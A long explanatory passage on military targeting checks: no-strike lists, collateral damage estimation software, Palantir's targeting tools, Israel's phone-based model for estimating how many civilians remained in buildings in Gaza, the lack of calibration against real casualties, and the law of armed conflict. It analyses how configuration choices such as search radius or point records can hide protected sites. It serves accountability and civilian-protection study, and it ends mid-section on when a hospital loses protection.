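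General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, said the aircraft had also come under missile fire. In The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016), he said the crew was looking for Taliban fighters and found the hospital instead. US forces believed they were attacking the building about 400 metres away. The inquiry found that nobody was firing from the hospital.

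In Kunduz the no-strike list was right, but nobody matched it to the building under attack. A check on the intended building could correctly have come back clear. To prevent the attack, someone would have had to compare the list with the building the crew was actually aiming at and warn the aircraft in time.

### Four ways to get a false "clear"

A check can run exactly as designed and still miss a protected place, for four reasons.

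| Reason | How it can happen |
|---|---|
| The place is absent | A new clinic has no record yet, or the search leaves out its type of building |
| The record is out of date | A school still has the code of the barracks that used to occupy the building |
| The location is wrong | The record gives an old address, as in Belgrade, or the coordinates are too rough |
| The information is in another system | An analyst noted changes at the Minab site in a tool with no link to the target database |

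In each case the person running the check sees the same result as for a place that really is clear. Repeating the search will not help unless someone has corrected the data. Comparing the result with a second database helps only if that database has a different source, because in Belgrade several databases contained the same wrong address.

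## What had software already taken over before language models?

Software already handled much of the work of estimating collateral damage and checking no-strike lists before anyone proposed giving these tasks to language-model agents. US programs calculated how far a weapon's effects would reach and searched for protected places near a target. In Gaza, the Israeli military also used software to estimate how many civilians were still inside a building. Engineers have tested the US blast calculations for years, but the Israeli military rarely compared its civilian estimates with the results of a strike.

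### Blast patterns instead of circles

In early 2003, planners usually estimated a bomb's effects by drawing a circle around the target. But terrain can block a blast, and a bomb does not throw its fragments evenly in all directions. A new US military program, FAST-CD (Fast Assessment Strike Tool – Collateral Damage), predicted an irregular pattern instead. According to *"Bugsplat" Predicts Bombs' Impact* (2003), a Military.com article from the month before the invasion of Iraq, the program accounted for the terrain, the weapon's size and shape, and the altitude of its release. It got the nickname "Bugsplat" because the pattern looked like a squashed insect.

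FAST-CD let a planner try a different bomb or release height and see whether the predicted damage pattern still covered the clinic across the road from the warehouse. The planner still had to recognise the building as a clinic and find out whether anyone was inside.

The published versions of the five-level method still rely mostly on fixed radii, which are cruder than a new pattern for each strike but simpler to apply.

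### The estimation software

US analysts today learn about the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool, or DCiDE. The Joint Targeting School's 2026 course materials include the software, with supporting imagery.

DCiDE is part of a larger package called the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes in an annual report, *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*. Staff use the package to locate a target, choose a weapon, measure the target's exact coordinates in three dimensions, prepare the CDE, and send the finished graphics to the appropriate databases. DCiDE handles the CDE and calculates how close friendly troops can safely be to the explosion. In the 2025 fiscal year, its developers updated it to match the July 2024 edition of the US rules and made the larger package work with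 MARS, the new target database.

Since one package covers all these steps, staff have fewer chances to copy a coordinate wrongly. But if the first coordinate is wrong, the error can pass into the choice of weapon, the collateral damage estimate and the graphics, which will all agree with one another. In Belgrade, reviewers similarly missed the error because they compared the target's coordinates with a database entry that contained the same mistake.

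DCiDE must answer quickly, so it uses simplified models of blast and debris. Engineers build and correct these models with slower, more detailed simulations and with live tests. For example, they have set off bombs buried in the ground and under a two-storey building, then measured the weight and speed of the debris. This work addresses the gap in knowledge about debris that the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged in their rules. Michael Gallamore, a Navy physicist who leads the programme's technical work, told NAVSEA, the Navy's ship and weapons engineering command, that the tests help his team judge how likely debris is to injure people, especially noncombatants. In its 2023 report, DOT&E noted that the munitions group had updated the tables of effects radii to reduce their error margins.

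In the 2025 fiscal year, the group's tools supported more than 500 strike packages, including those for the US attack on Iranian nuclear sites that June, and had over 18,000 user accounts. These figures cover all of the group's weapons software, so DCiDE alone probably has fewer users.

The tests can make the predicted reach of a blast more accurate, but not the estimate of how many people are in a building. The analyst still has to identify unlisted buildings and judge whether a delayed fuse would defeat the purpose of the strike.

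### Palantir's target board and search tool

Palantir's software automates different parts of the work, namely tracking a target through its approvals and searching for protected places around it.

Palantir's Target Workbench, which the US Air Force uses, tracks targets through each stage of targeting. The company's sales brochure, *Target Workbench* (2023), describes a board with a column for each stage. Staff move a target across the board from identification to strike and then to damage assessment. Each customer names its own stages and decides which approvals a sensitive target needs. Staff can attach photographs and documents to a target, and the software logs every change. It also limits what each user sees, so an imagery analyst might see only the targets under investigation or awaiting approval.

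The board can warn users that their intelligence about a target is getting old, and it can show nearby entries from the no-strike list (NSL). Palantir describes both the warnings and the approvals as configurable, so one customer could have a warning that staff can dismiss where another has a hard stop, which blocks the target until a named person resolves the problem.

The search tool is the Collateral Concern Check. Palantir's *Collateral Concerns*, part of its guide for software developers, describes such a check as a "deliberate step" before anyone approves an operation. According to Palantir engineer Arnav Jagasia in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the software searches a circle around the proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians may be. It always searches the no-strike list. The customer chooses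 any other data to include, the radius of the circle, and how many times staff must run the check before a strike.

Customers can organise the other data into their own lists. According to Palantir's *Collateral Concern List*, a site can be on several lists, and each list can have guidance attached. For example, a command might keep a list of schools serving as shelters, with an instruction to call the aid organisation that runs them.

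Automating the no-strike check makes staff less likely to forget it and lets them repeat it with little effort just before a strike. The check finds listed places but does not calculate what a weapon would do to them, so an analyst still has to prepare the collateral damage estimate (CDE). Whether the check finds any listed places also depends on its settings.

### How a setting can hide a hospital

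Suppose the no-strike list gives a hospital's location as a single point at its main entrance. The hospital's far wing ends 120 metres from the entrance, and the target is 60 metres beyond that wing, in the same direction. The target is therefore 180 metres from the recorded point but only 60 metres from the nearest ward.

| Search radius | Hospital recorded as a point | Hospital recorded with its outline |
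|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Missed | Missed |
| 100 m | Missed | Found |
| 200 m | Found | Found |

A 100-metre search can miss a protected building that the no-strike list records as a single point, because that point may be more than 100 metres from the target while one wing of the building is much closer. If the chosen weapon has a hazard radius of 90 metres, the end of that wing can be well inside the hazard area even though the search finds nothing. The record is accurate and the software has worked correctly, so repeating the check would give the same result.

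To be sure of finding a site recorded as a point, the user has to allow for the size of the site as well as the reach of the weapon:

search radius ≥ hazard radius + distance from the recorded point to the farthest part of the site

Here that is 90 + 120 = 210 metres. But without an outline, the user may not know how far the hospital extends, and so can't calculate the margin. A very large radius would avoid this problem but would return many more results. A 210-metre radius covers more than four times the area of a 100-metre one, and in a dense city most of the extra results would be places the weapon could not reach. Staff who have to clear dozens of irrelevant results for every target have a reason to shorten the radius.

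Palantir's software can handle both sites with an outline and sites with only a point, and *Geometry-Based Collateral Concern Candidate* tells developers to use a different data type for each. Someone has to supply the outlines. Image-recognition software could draft missing ones by tracing buildings in satellite images, but a person would still have to decide which buildings belong to a hospital, for example, and someone would have to update the outline if the hospital added a wing.

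The choice of data can hide a site in the same way. The no-strike list can leave out ordinary homes, so a customer who searches only that list could get no matches in the middle of a housing estate.

### Adding newer data

Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the NSL can be out of date and want customers to add more recent sources, such as phone locations, social media posts, and photographs or videos from aid groups. Much of this material is in documents and images that staff have no time to read during a fast campaign. Target Workbench has optional AI that scans it for signs of civilians, including people only passing through an area. Users confirm or reject each detection, and confirmed detections can be used in later checks. Esteban Burgos-Herrera, another Palantir engineer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI gives a trained officer better data and leaves the decision to that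 officer.

This could help with the places that lists cover worst, such as a mobile clinic or a school that filled with families last week. It also requires someone to decide whether a blurred group of people in a video is a family. If that person rejects a correct detection, it is left out of the checks.

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help militaries, for instance by modelling damage to civilian infrastructure in a way that accounts for local building materials. She also sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time it takes to understand who lives around a target.

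David Deptula, the retired general who criticised the casualty limits in the war against Islamic State, welcomes the tools but doubts that a lack of technology slowed strikes. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He blames the rules, which for some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. If he is right, a faster search would have saved little of that time, although better evidence might have helped planners meet the standard.

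Deptula also thinks such tools would be of little use in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day and important commanders in deep bunkers far from civilians. An unnamed Pentagon official disagreed and told the magazine that speed raises the risk to civilians and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. Deptula's argument works for remote bunkers but is weaker for the railways, ports and power stations that US forces would probably also attack, because many of them are in cities.

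The Pentagon has continued to build such tools. According to The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence took advantage of the spread of the Maven Smart System to develop a tool that would show commands more about the civilians around them. Meanwhile, the Pentagon cut the centre's staff.

### Estimating who was still in a building in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used automated systems to find targets and then software to estimate how many civilians each strike would endanger. Every target the systems found needed an estimate. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, has said that analysts used to produce about 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that a system called the Gospel produced 100 a day.

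The fullest account of the estimates comes from Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. In the most careful cases, officers hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby, or tried to trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building. Tracing the phones could take more than an hour. Seventeen of the people interviewed said that, early in the war, officers often lacked time for these checks when targeting low-ranking militants and used a simple statistical model instead.

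The military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. Software counted the working phones in each sector from the signals that reached cell towers. By comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels, it estimated the share of residents who had stayed. Officers then assumed that people had left the targeted building at the same rate as the rest of the sector:

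estimated occupants = pre-war residents of the building × share of the sector's residents still there

Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* gives the example of a building that used to house ten people, which should now hold five if half the neighbourhood has left.

Other accounts describe more inputs. Two people told The Washington Post that software combined phone signals with image recognition on drone footage to count the civilians in an area. An app called Map It gave soldiers live estimates of possible civilian casualties in areas under evacuation. Units may have used different methods, since several officers described practices that varied by unit.

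Human Rights Watch (2024) found what appears to be some of the underlying data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, where the military had apparently published it by mistake. For each of the 620 blocks, the data included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census, people's movements, and the number of attacks so far. Human Rights Watch could not confirm exactly how the military used the data, but the data supports the anonymous officers' description of the system.

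### Where the estimates went wrong

The model could be wrong about a single building even when its count for the whole sector was right. Suppose a sector has 40 buildings that each housed 10 people before the war, and a quarter of the residents remain. The model spreads those 100 people evenly, putting 2.5 in each building. If 50 of them are sheltering in one house, the estimate for that house is too low by a factor of 20. Three officers told Kingsley that the model ignored this kind of crowding, which is common in war.

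Just Security compares the method with an Allied estimate of German tank production in the Second World War. Mathematicians used serial numbers from captured tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. German records later showed 245, while spies had put the figure at 1,400. But an officer planning a strike needs the number of people in one building, which an accurate national total does not provide.

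A strike on 16 November 2023 shows how large the error could be. It hit the Malaka family's three-storey house, though the Israeli military said it was aiming at a tunnel on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war, but two brothers who survived said 52 were inside that day because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 of them died.

Most of the neighbourhood had left by then, so the model would have estimated that only a handful of people remained. This is the reporters' reconstruction, and the military has not released its own estimate. Even if nobody had left the area, the formula as the reporters describe it would have given 16, less than a third of the true number.

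The software also counted a silent phone as a person who had left, so its estimates were too low when people had no electricity to charge their phones, and network failures made whole districts look empty. Phone service across Gaza failed several hours before the Malaka strike, so tracing the residents' phones by hand might have suggested that the house was empty. Phone signals give only a rough location, and Human Rights Watch warns that commanders could wrongly conclude that an area has few civilians in it.

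The estimates became less reliable as time passed, and eight officers said that hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to the militant group Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had already left, and the strike killed two women. The air force was supposed to recheck how many civilians were present before a strike but did not always do so.

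One intelligence officer gave +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, a harsher account of the first week, saying that "you didn't really count people" in each house because nobody could tell whether they were at home. Fortune (2024), summarising the magazine's investigation, reported that some of the systems often gave the wrong number of people in a building.

The Israeli military also had little chance to learn from its mistakes. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets said it rarely tried to count the civilians killed in a strike, even when it reviewed the strike. From November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's results were dangerously inaccurate.

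### The casualty limits and the Israeli reply

Officers compared these estimates with limits on how many civilians a strike could endanger. Like the US NCV, the limits determined who could approve an attack.

| Period or target | Reported limit per strike | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| From 7 October 2023 | 20, on a mid-ranking officer's authority | Kingsley |
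| Suspected junior militants, first weeks | 15 or 20; one officer recalled a drop to 5 and a later rise | +972 Magazine |
| Low-ranking militants posing no imminent threat, from 5 November 2023 | 10 without special permission | Kingsley |
| Some senior Hamas commanders | More than 100, with approval from senior leaders | Kingsley |

On 8 October, the high command also set a limit of 500 endangered civilians a day across all strikes, then removed it two days later. By late January 2024, officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes that endangered civilians, unless the target was one of the most senior Hamas commanders.

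An estimate that is too low weakens any such limit. The Malaka house had 52 people inside, far more than even the limit of 20, but an estimate of a few people would have fallen below the stricter limit of 10. The higher limits and the poor estimates both increased the danger to civilians, but the published evidence does not show how many deaths each caused.

The Israeli military denies much of this. It told +972 Magazine that it examines each target individually and does not attack when it expects excessive harm to civilians. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that its methods were lawful and that Hamas hides among civilians. It did not answer the newspaper's questions about the statistical model or the questions that Human Rights Watch (2024) sent in May 2024.

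Some of the Israeli military's defence concerns how it chooses targets rather than how it counts civilians. It describes Lavender, a system that rates how likely a person is to be a militant, as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan as saying that such tools are only a very early step in targeting. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain how officers estimated the number of people in a house once they had chosen it.

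The military said in a statement to The Washington Post that its tools have "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Testing that claim would require comparing the estimates with actual deaths, which the officers say the military seldom counted.

Just Security suggests the military might also argue that, early in the war, a rough statistical estimate was better than none. This is plausible for an urgent strike but less convincing as a reason to rely on the model routinely, because Israeli drones watched Gaza around the clock and officers could often have looked at the building first. Israeli Air Force analysts urged their colleagues to use drones more for this purpose in November and December 2023, but little or nothing changed for at least several weeks, according to internal military assessments reviewed by the Times.

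## How accurate are the estimates, and which civilian deaths can the checks prevent?

The US military tries to count the civilians its strikes kill, but it has not published a comparison of those counts with its forecasts. The Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians its strikes killed in Gaza.

Such a comparison would show whether the collateral damage estimate (CDE) is calibrated, meaning that the total predicted casualties over many strikes roughly match the actual total. A single strike is weak evidence, because an estimate of 2 casualties can be sound even if the strike hurts nobody. But if 100 strikes with an estimate of 2 caused 600 casualties, analysts would know that the method underestimated casualties in such cases by a factor of three.

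According to Defense Daily, the Joint Staff's Joint Civilian Casualty Study called in 2010 for testing the estimates against real data. Larry Lewis, one of the study's authors, repeated the call with Ryan Goodman in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* in 2018. They wrote that nobody had ever calibrated the estimation process. They thought the estimates could be too high or too low, and that correcting the high ones would give commanders more freedom to act. Asked in early 2021 how well the estimation software DCiDE reduces civilian casualties, Lewis replied that "we don't really have an answer". *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a report for the US research organisation CNA, noted that militaries still did not use operational results to refine their models.

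### What the published figures show

The most favourable figures come from the law professor Gregory McNeal, in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, which draws on public documents and interviews. He reports that less than 1 percent of pre-planned operations that followed the process caused collateral damage. He attributes 70 percent of those cases to failure to identify the target, 22 percent to weapon malfunctions and 8 percent to a deliberate decision that the military advantage outweighed the harm.

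McNeal does not say how many operations these figures cover or how anyone established that the other operations harmed no civilians. His three causes add up to 100 percent with no separate category for bystanders nobody had noticed, so he may have counted them under failed identification. The 1 percent applies only to planned operations in which staff followed every step. In the later war against Islamic State, most strikes were dynamic rather than planned in advance.

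The journalist Azmat Khan investigated that war for The New York Times in 2021, in work reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* pages. She sued and obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, they found the exact point of impact and people who had survived or seen the strike.

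The causes looked different on the ground. In this table, casualties include both injuries and deaths. The shares overlap because one strike can go wrong in several ways.

| Cause | Military's records | Sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians mistaken for the enemy | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of casualties |
| Civilians present but undetected | A fifth of cases | 37% of incidents, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
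| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon's release | More than half of cases, 10% of casualties | No figure given |

For a few strikes, the records also show what the military expected beforehand.

| Strike | Expected civilian harm | Military's later count of deaths | Reporters' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-bomb factory, Hawija, June 2015 | 0 | Up to 70 | None given |
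| "Staging areas", Tokhar, July 2016 | No civilians thought present | 7 to 24 | More than 120 |
| "Foreign fighter headquarters", Mosul, January 2017 | 0 | 0 until 2020 | 16 |
| Two snipers, Mosul, March 2017 | Civilians thought unlikely; no estimate made just before the strike | 105 | None given |

These cases show that a forecast of zero can be badly wrong, but they don't establish how often that happened across the whole campaign. Khan's files cover only strikes that someone had reported for harming civilians. They leave out strikes in which the military expected no casualties and caused none, and there may have been many of those.

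### The Pentagon's defence

The coalition's own totals suggest that its strikes seldom killed civilians. CJTF-OIR's *Monthly Civilian Casualty Report* (2020), from the US-led task force fighting Islamic State, lists 34,826 strikes and at least 1,377 civilians killed from August 2014 to April 2020, or about four deaths per 100 strikes. The task force says it follows "a rigid targeting process" for every strike. Captain Bill Urban, then a spokesman for US Central Command, told the Times that mistakes happen even with the best technology, and that the enemy deliberately based itself among civilians. In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general also found the targeting process sound, according to a redacted version of the inspector general's report.

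Most of this defence concerns whether staff followed the procedure. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports a similar answer from Central Command, which said it had found no errors in the vetting or the collateral damage estimate for a strike that killed a student named Abdul-Rahman. Analysts can apply the method correctly to wrong information, so a review that finds no procedural error does not show that the estimate was accurate.

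The rate of four deaths per 100 strikes is direct evidence about outcomes, but it is only as good as the count of deaths.

### Why the true number is hard to establish

The military based most of its counts on what could be seen from the air. Investigators visited the site in only one of the 1,311 assessments and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Urban said visits might be impossible in hostile territory. In *Lesson from Mosul and Raqqa* (2018), written evidence to the British Parliament, Lewis explained that a video may show several people killed while dozens more lie under the rubble. He doubted Britain's report of a single civilian casualty from more than 1,700 strikes, because that rate was far below the coalition's and below any previously seen in Afghanistan.

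About 37 percent of the credible cases began with journalists or aid groups investigating on the ground, and in those cases the military's death tolls roughly matched outside reporting. In the other cases, Khan's team found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. Even that count excluded the wives and children of Islamic State fighters, whose details were hard to verify.

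Lewis says independent counts can be too high, and their accuracy also depends on timing. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns*, which discusses Israel's strikes on Iran, points out that many attacks in quick succession delay verification and that some injuries become fatal later. A fair test of the US method would also have to count the injured, because a CDE includes them.

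### Five ways civilians come to harm

When a forecast proves wrong, staff still need to find out which check should have caught the problem. Lewis and Ilachinski sort the cases into two types, based on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They distinguish collateral damage, in which forces attack a real military target and hurt civilians near it, from misidentification, in which the target itself turns out to be civilian. The verdicts in this table follow from how the two US checks work.

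| What happens | Could a no-strike check catch it? | Could a damage estimate catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forces expect collateral damage and accept it | Yes, if a listed place is at risk | Yes |
| Civilians are present unexpectedly | Only if they are at a listed place | Only if surveillance or population figures reveal them |
| The weapon has unexpected effects | It can find listed places nearby but cannot predict the effects | Partly, for weapons that miss; not for secondary explosions |
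| Forces misperceive civilians as a threat | Only if the civilians are at a listed place | No |
| Forces attach correct information to the wrong place or person | Only if staff check the place actually under attack and it is listed | No |

When forces already expect a strike to harm civilians, the checks can do no more, and the outcome depends on the commander. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), a legal study of the same military files, describes a case from early 2017. Planners were about to strike a house where they believed Islamic State fighters slept when someone saw three children on the roof. The targeting team added the children to the casualty worksheet. It also reclassified the house as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that could justify the higher estimate without review by a higher authority. The strike went ahead. Reporters who later visited found that 12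 civilians had died and saw no sign of an Islamic State target.

Lewis and Ilachinski found that most harm was unexpected. Often civilians were inside a building where no camera could see them. In Tokhar, villagers had walked to four houses at the edge of the hamlet every night for a month to escape the fighting. An estimate could have included them only if analysts had known of this habit, and a no-strike check would have flagged the houses only if someone had listed them. Some of the military's scans for civilians lasted as little as 11 seconds.

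Analysts can also see civilians and misjudge what their presence means. Before a strike in Mosul in March 2016, video showed ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site. The military classed them as passing through and decided that attacking at night would protect them. One participant in the validation meeting objected that the children probably lived there, given local customs about where children may play. The military later accepted that ten children had died, while reporters counted 21 dead from one family.

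Neither check can protect people who walk into the area after the weapon is released, because both checks are finished by then. A wider camera view or a second surveillance aircraft might reveal these people in time to abort. Such arrivals account for many incidents but relatively few casualties.

The published radii partly allow for weapons that miss, but the method leaves out secondary explosions. In Hawija, analysts identified a shed as the only collateral structure at risk, although occupied apartment buildings ringed the area and displaced families were living among the workshops. The Dutch air force, which dropped the bombs, would fly only missions with an estimate of zero. The US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that his staff had spent hours "working and reworking this target" to get an acceptable figure, and that this was standard practice in the campaign.

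A smaller weapon can make a strike safer, but at Hawija the main danger was the explosives in the factory, which would have been there whatever bomb was used. One official quoted by The Intercept (2022) doubted that anyone could have predicted so large an explosion. Planners could still have foreseen the risk of a secondary explosion, even if they may not have been able to predict its exact size. Of the strikes with secondary explosions that Khan's team examined on the ground, at least half had hit places where planners could have expected such an explosion, such as bomb factories or a power station.

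### When the target is wrong

Misperception usually begins with ordinary behaviour. In November 2016 a US task force saw white bags in a Syrian compound and took them for bomb ingredients. It struck a truck that had left the compound, took what looked like a secondary explosion as confirmation, and then bombed three buildings. The military's review found no explosives and concluded that the compound was probably a cotton gin.

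In other cases, the intelligence is right but forces apply it to the wrong people. A drone crew may follow a fighter's car, lose it in traffic and pick up a similar one, or one unit may hand over a target to another that then looks at a different building. The attacks on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the hospital in Kunduz both fit this pattern. A no-strike check can help when the misidentified building is a protected place, as both of these were, but a family's house or car usually isn't on the no-strike list.

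A damage estimate offers no such help if the analyst has misidentified the target. Suppose the warehouse in the earlier example is really a home for 12 civilians. The analyst measures the distance to the clinic, chooses a delayed fuse and correctly reports that the clinic is safe. The estimate leaves out the 12 residents because the analyst believes the building is purely military, so the strike could still kill them even if every figure for the neighbours is right.

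How often misidentification causes civilian harm is disputed. Lewis and Ilachinski report that it explained about half of the civilian harm incidents they studied in Afghanistan, where the military had assumed that nearly all harm was collateral damage. That share does not apply directly to planned air strikes, because the forces in Afghanistan recorded harm from every type of operation, including checkpoint shootings, which no CDE would cover. McNeal puts the share due to misidentification at 70 percent, while in the military's files for Iraq and Syria it is 4 percent.

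The low figure is the least convincing, because the military can record a misidentification only if it discovers that the people it killed were not fighters, which is hard from the air. Lewis and a colleague made this argument in a dissenting footnote to the Joint Staff's 2018 review of civilian casualties. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon review of civilian casualties resulting from United States operations* reports that the review itself found the guidance on identifying targets sufficient and concluded that it did not increase the risk to civilians. Lewis also helped to write the 2010 study, the 2018 call for calibration and the CNA report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate researchers. Khan's visits offer a partial check from outside. Misidentification accounted for 17 percent of the incidents at the sites she visited, which is well below half,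 but those incidents caused nearly a third of the casualties there.

### Using outcomes to correct the forecasts

Calculating an uncalibrated forecast in a second instead of an hour doesn't make it more accurate. The speed may even lead to worse underestimates when planners search for a low number. Suppose five combinations of weapon and aimpoint would each cause 4 casualties, and the model's estimates for them are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The model is right on average, but a planner who picks the lowest estimate expects 2 casualties and causes 4. A program that tried hundreds of combinations would have more chances to find one whose casualties the model badly underestimates.

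Analysts could use recorded outcomes to correct this. They would group past strikes by weapon, type of building and time of day, compare forecasts with results in each group, and adjust the population tables or casualty factors where they were consistently wrong. Lewis and Goodman suggested in 2018 that machine learning could help find these errors. Just Security later proposed a similar process for the Israeli model, using drone footage to check its predictions before a strike and casualty reviews to refine them afterwards.

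Outcomes could also bring misidentification into the forecast. If the chance of a wrong target is known for a given type of strike, then:

expected casualties = expected casualties among neighbours + chance of a wrong target × people inside

If, hypothetically, 2 percent of targets were wrong and each building held 10 people, the formula would add 0.2 expected casualties per strike to an estimate of zero for the neighbours, or 20 over 100 strikes. The formula could not show which targets were wrong, but it would stop a commander from taking an estimate of zero to mean that no civilian will be hurt.

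International forces in Afghanistan used such records to change their operations, though not the estimates. They logged each incident with its date, location, unit and type of operation, and CNA reviewed the trends every month. In early 2011 Lewis noticed that several types of operation were becoming more dangerous for civilians. Commanders made changes, and the trend soon reversed. Lewis says nobody did the same in Mosul and Raqqa, although the rate of civilian casualties rose in both cities.

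The existing records would be a poor basis for calibration. The assessment forms that Khan obtained have no specific boxes for the causes of an error, and many are incomplete. Their casualty counts can also be wrong. For the strike on the supposed headquarters in Mosul in January 2017, the military predicted no civilian deaths, watched 82 seconds of video afterwards and recorded none. The military did not acknowledge the casualties until September 2020, and until then a program trained on its files would have treated the forecast as correct.

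The records also don't always show what part software played in a strike. When The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars asked whether AI had helped to select the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman, Central Command said it had "no way of knowing". Without that information, nobody can compare the accuracy of AI-assisted strikes with that of other strikes.

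## Does passing the checks make a strike lawful?

A strike can pass both checks and still be illegal, even if the collateral damage estimate (CDE) is accurate and the no-strike list (NSL) is complete. The checks give a commander only some of the facts needed to judge whether a strike is lawful. The commander must also know what the enemy uses the target for, what the attack would achieve and whether a less harmful attack would do as well. Conversely, a strike with a "high" estimate can be lawful if the military advantage is great enough.

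### What the law requires

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions (text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs). Three of its articles contain the duties that the checks are meant to help fulfil.

Article 51 bans attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, including disproportionate ones.

Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives. A building qualifies only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If it is unclear whether a place that civilians normally use, such as a house or school, makes such a contribution, attackers must presume that it does not.

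Article 57 sets out what "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do to respect these limits. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive harm. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

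| Check | Duty it serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target vetting | Verify that the target is a military objective | Whether its use has changed since the latest intelligence |
| No-strike check | Verify that the target has no special protection | The status of every place that is not on the list |
| CDE, levels 1 to 4 | Choose weapons and methods that reduce harm | Whether attacking a different target would be safer |
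| CDE, level 5 | Refrain from attacks with excessive expected harm | The military advantage, and whether the harm is excessive |

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Iran did the same, and Israel never signed, so the treaty binds none of the three. Customary law, which arises from the general practice of states, binds them without a signature. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by the legal researcher Natali Gbele on Völkerrechtsblog, counts the duty to verify targets as part of customary law.

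The Pentagon's Law of War Manual treats distinction and proportionality as binding principles, according to the excerpt in a course reader, *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). The Manual used to deny that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023, the Pentagon changed its position. Under the new wording, which Lawfare quotes, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A critical commentary, *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), notes that the Pentagon used to think such a presumption would probably increase the danger to civilians.

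### A clear result is not evidence of a military target

Suppose the target database lists a building as a militia office, but the militia left last year and three families have moved in. The no-strike list has no entry for the building, so the check comes back clear. The software has correctly reported that the building isn't on the list, but the list often leaves out ordinary homes, so the result gives no reason to think the building is military. If the commander starts from a presumption of protection, someone has to supply evidence of military use, such as recent images of fighters using the building.

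Legal protection does not depend on a no-strike list either. Article 12 of the protocol invites warring parties to tell each other where their fixed medical units are, but an attacker has a duty to respect those units even if nobody has reported them.

According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, which takes a mainly US military perspective, the commander must have a reasonable level of certainty, a standard that legal sources explain in slightly different ways. How much checking the law requires depends on what is feasible, which Völkerrechtsblog defines as what is practicable with the information, time and technical means available.

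Better software can therefore make the duty stricter. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the law professor Jessica Dorsey make this argument in *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 article for Opinio Juris. If an analyst can open last week's satellite image in seconds, it is harder to defend a strike based on one from ten years ago.

The Pentagon puts more weight on speed. In announcing the 2023 changes, it affirmed that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information available at the time. Information that a commander's own software could have retrieved in seconds was arguably available, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to, except when checking would take an hour and the target may leave in ten minutes.

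The duty to take precautions also continues after the check. At a roundtable published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), one speaker described precautions as a continuous obligation that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. If a check comes back clear at 9 a.m. and the crew sees children in the yard at noon, the earlier result does not excuse the crew from taking further precautions.

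### When a hospital loses its protection

A no-strike check can also return a correct warning without settling whether a strike would be lawful. Suppose a drone films men firing a mortar from the car park of a listed hospital. The hospital may lose its special protection, but several conditions must first be met, and most of them concern events that no list records.

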